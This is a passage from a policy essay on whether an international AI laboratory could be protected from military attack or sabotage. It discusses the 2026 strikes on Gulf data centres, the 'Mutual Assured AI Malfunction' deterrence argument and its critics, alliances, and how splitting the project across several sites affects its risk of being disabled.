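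Legal immunity would add almost no protection against an enemy's attack. A host promises to keep its own officials out and to take reasonable steps against intruders, but it can't promise that an enemy's air force will stay away. In April 2024 an Israeli air strike destroyed an Iranian consular building in Damascus and killed several senior officers. Syria, the host, had broken no promise. Israel said the building was military, and a state that attacked an AI laboratory would probably say the same about it.

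A separate agreement with likely attackers could do more. In 1988 India and Pakistan promised not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they have exchanged lists of those facilities every January since 1992, through several military crises. A laboratory's members could offer the United States, China and Russia a similar agreement, with inspections to verify that the site did no military work. The agreement would be much easier to reach before the laboratory's models became important to any country's defence.

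### The Gulf, 2026

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage, power failures and water damage from firefighting. Banks and payment companies lost services, and Amazon advised customers in the region to move their work elsewhere. These seem to have been the first military strikes to put a large cloud company's data centres out of action.

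Amazon groups its data centres in each region so that if one group fails, the others can take over. The strikes badly affected two of the three groups in the Emirates. Backups in the same small country protect customers against a fire or a power cut, but not against a war. A laboratory that split its computers between two sites in one host state would have the same problem.

Iran's Fars news agency said the Bahrain site was a target because such centres supported the enemy's military and intelligence work. Nobody has published what the servers were running, so outsiders cannot tell whether the attacks were lawful. Neither host country had joined the bombing of Iran, but both had American bases, and the data centres belonged to an American company that works for the US military. An AI laboratory might become a target because of who owned its servers, even if its work was entirely civilian.

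### The sabotage argument

Some strategists expect attacks on AI projects even without a war. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that if one state were about to build AI far more capable than people, a rival would sabotage the project. The rival would fear that the state might use the AI to dominate others, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone.

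A state trying to stop a rival from dominating AI would probably begin with spying and covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run. If that failed, it could attack the power supply or cooling systems, and finally bomb the data centres, which are too big to hide. Since every great power can expect this, none can safely race for dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They want governments to make it more stable by agreeing on what would provoke sabotage, and by keeping large data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

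Critics mostly attack the comparison with nuclear weapons. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who works on AI policy, points out that everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, but nobody can say exactly when an AI project becomes intolerable. Sabotage might also delay a project by only a few months. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, worries that a government might bomb a harmless project or miss a dangerous one, because satellites can find a new data centre but not a better training method. The RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr warned that threats of this kind could make war more likely.

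Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja replied that the threat of sabotage can deter even when sabotage isn't certain. A leader who might lose a project worth hundreds of billions of dollars has good reason to be careful, even without knowing exactly what would provoke an attack. That seems right for calm, well-informed leaders. The argument is less reassuring about a government that believes its rival is months from overwhelming power, because waiting would then look more dangerous than attacking.

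### A safer target or a more tempting one

A shared laboratory changes this reasoning mainly by changing who is left out. Each great power that joins has less reason to sabotage the project, because it will share the results. A project that excluded China would look to Beijing much like an American one, particularly if Americans held most of the votes. If it also banned frontier training everywhere else, outsiders would have even more reason to attack, because they could no longer catch up on their own.

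Alliances probably protect a site from attack more than immunity does. All seven founders of the European Future AI Initiative belong to NATO, whose members treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all. A missile strike on its laboratory would therefore risk war with the United States as well as Europe. A laboratory in neutral Switzerland would lack this protection but would also be less likely to become a target in a war between other countries. Covert sabotage is harder to deter, because the victims may spend months arguing about who did it.

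Having several sites would make the project harder to stop, but only if each site could carry on alone. Suppose an attacker has an 80% chance of disabling any one site, and the chances are independent. If the project has four sites and can continue with any one of them, the attacker must disable all four, in up to four countries, and has about a 41% chance of doing so (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). If the project needs all four to train its models, disabling any one is enough. The attacker then has an 80% chance of success with its first strike, and a 96% chance overall if it can strike a second site when the first attempt fails. Splitting one training run across several countries, to stop any single host from seizing it, could therefore make the project easier to sabotage.

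A shared site would probably be safer from open bombing than a national laboratory, especially if the great powers were members or the host had strong allies. But it would be more exposed to spies and saboteurs because its staff would come from more countries. The risk of attack is the strongest reason to let outsiders inspect the site. Inspectors from a rival state would learn something about where to strike, but they could also reassure their government that an attack was unnecessary.

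### What to watch and what to test

The full Washington appeals court may soon decide whether the US government can treat a developer's built-in limits as a security risk. If it lets the ruling in the government's favour stand, companies that want defence contracts will have a strong reason not to build such limits, and a peaceful laboratory may struggle to find an American contractor willing to train its models.

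Members could test a peaceful-use clause before relying on it. They could hire former military planners to use a model through ordinary civilian accounts, have them disguise twenty military tasks, such as planning an attack on a port, and count how many the inspectors caught. If the inspectors caught only three, the members would know that the clause in practice covered little more than work at the site, and could limit access to the model instead.

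Amazon and the governments of Bahrain and the Emirates could publish which kinds of customers were using the damaged servers, to show how close civilian computing came to military work. It is harder to test whether rivals would leave a shared laboratory alone, but its founders could ask Beijing and Washington to sign a promise not to attack a site that their own inspectors could enter. If both refused, the founders should build the laboratory as though an attack were likely.
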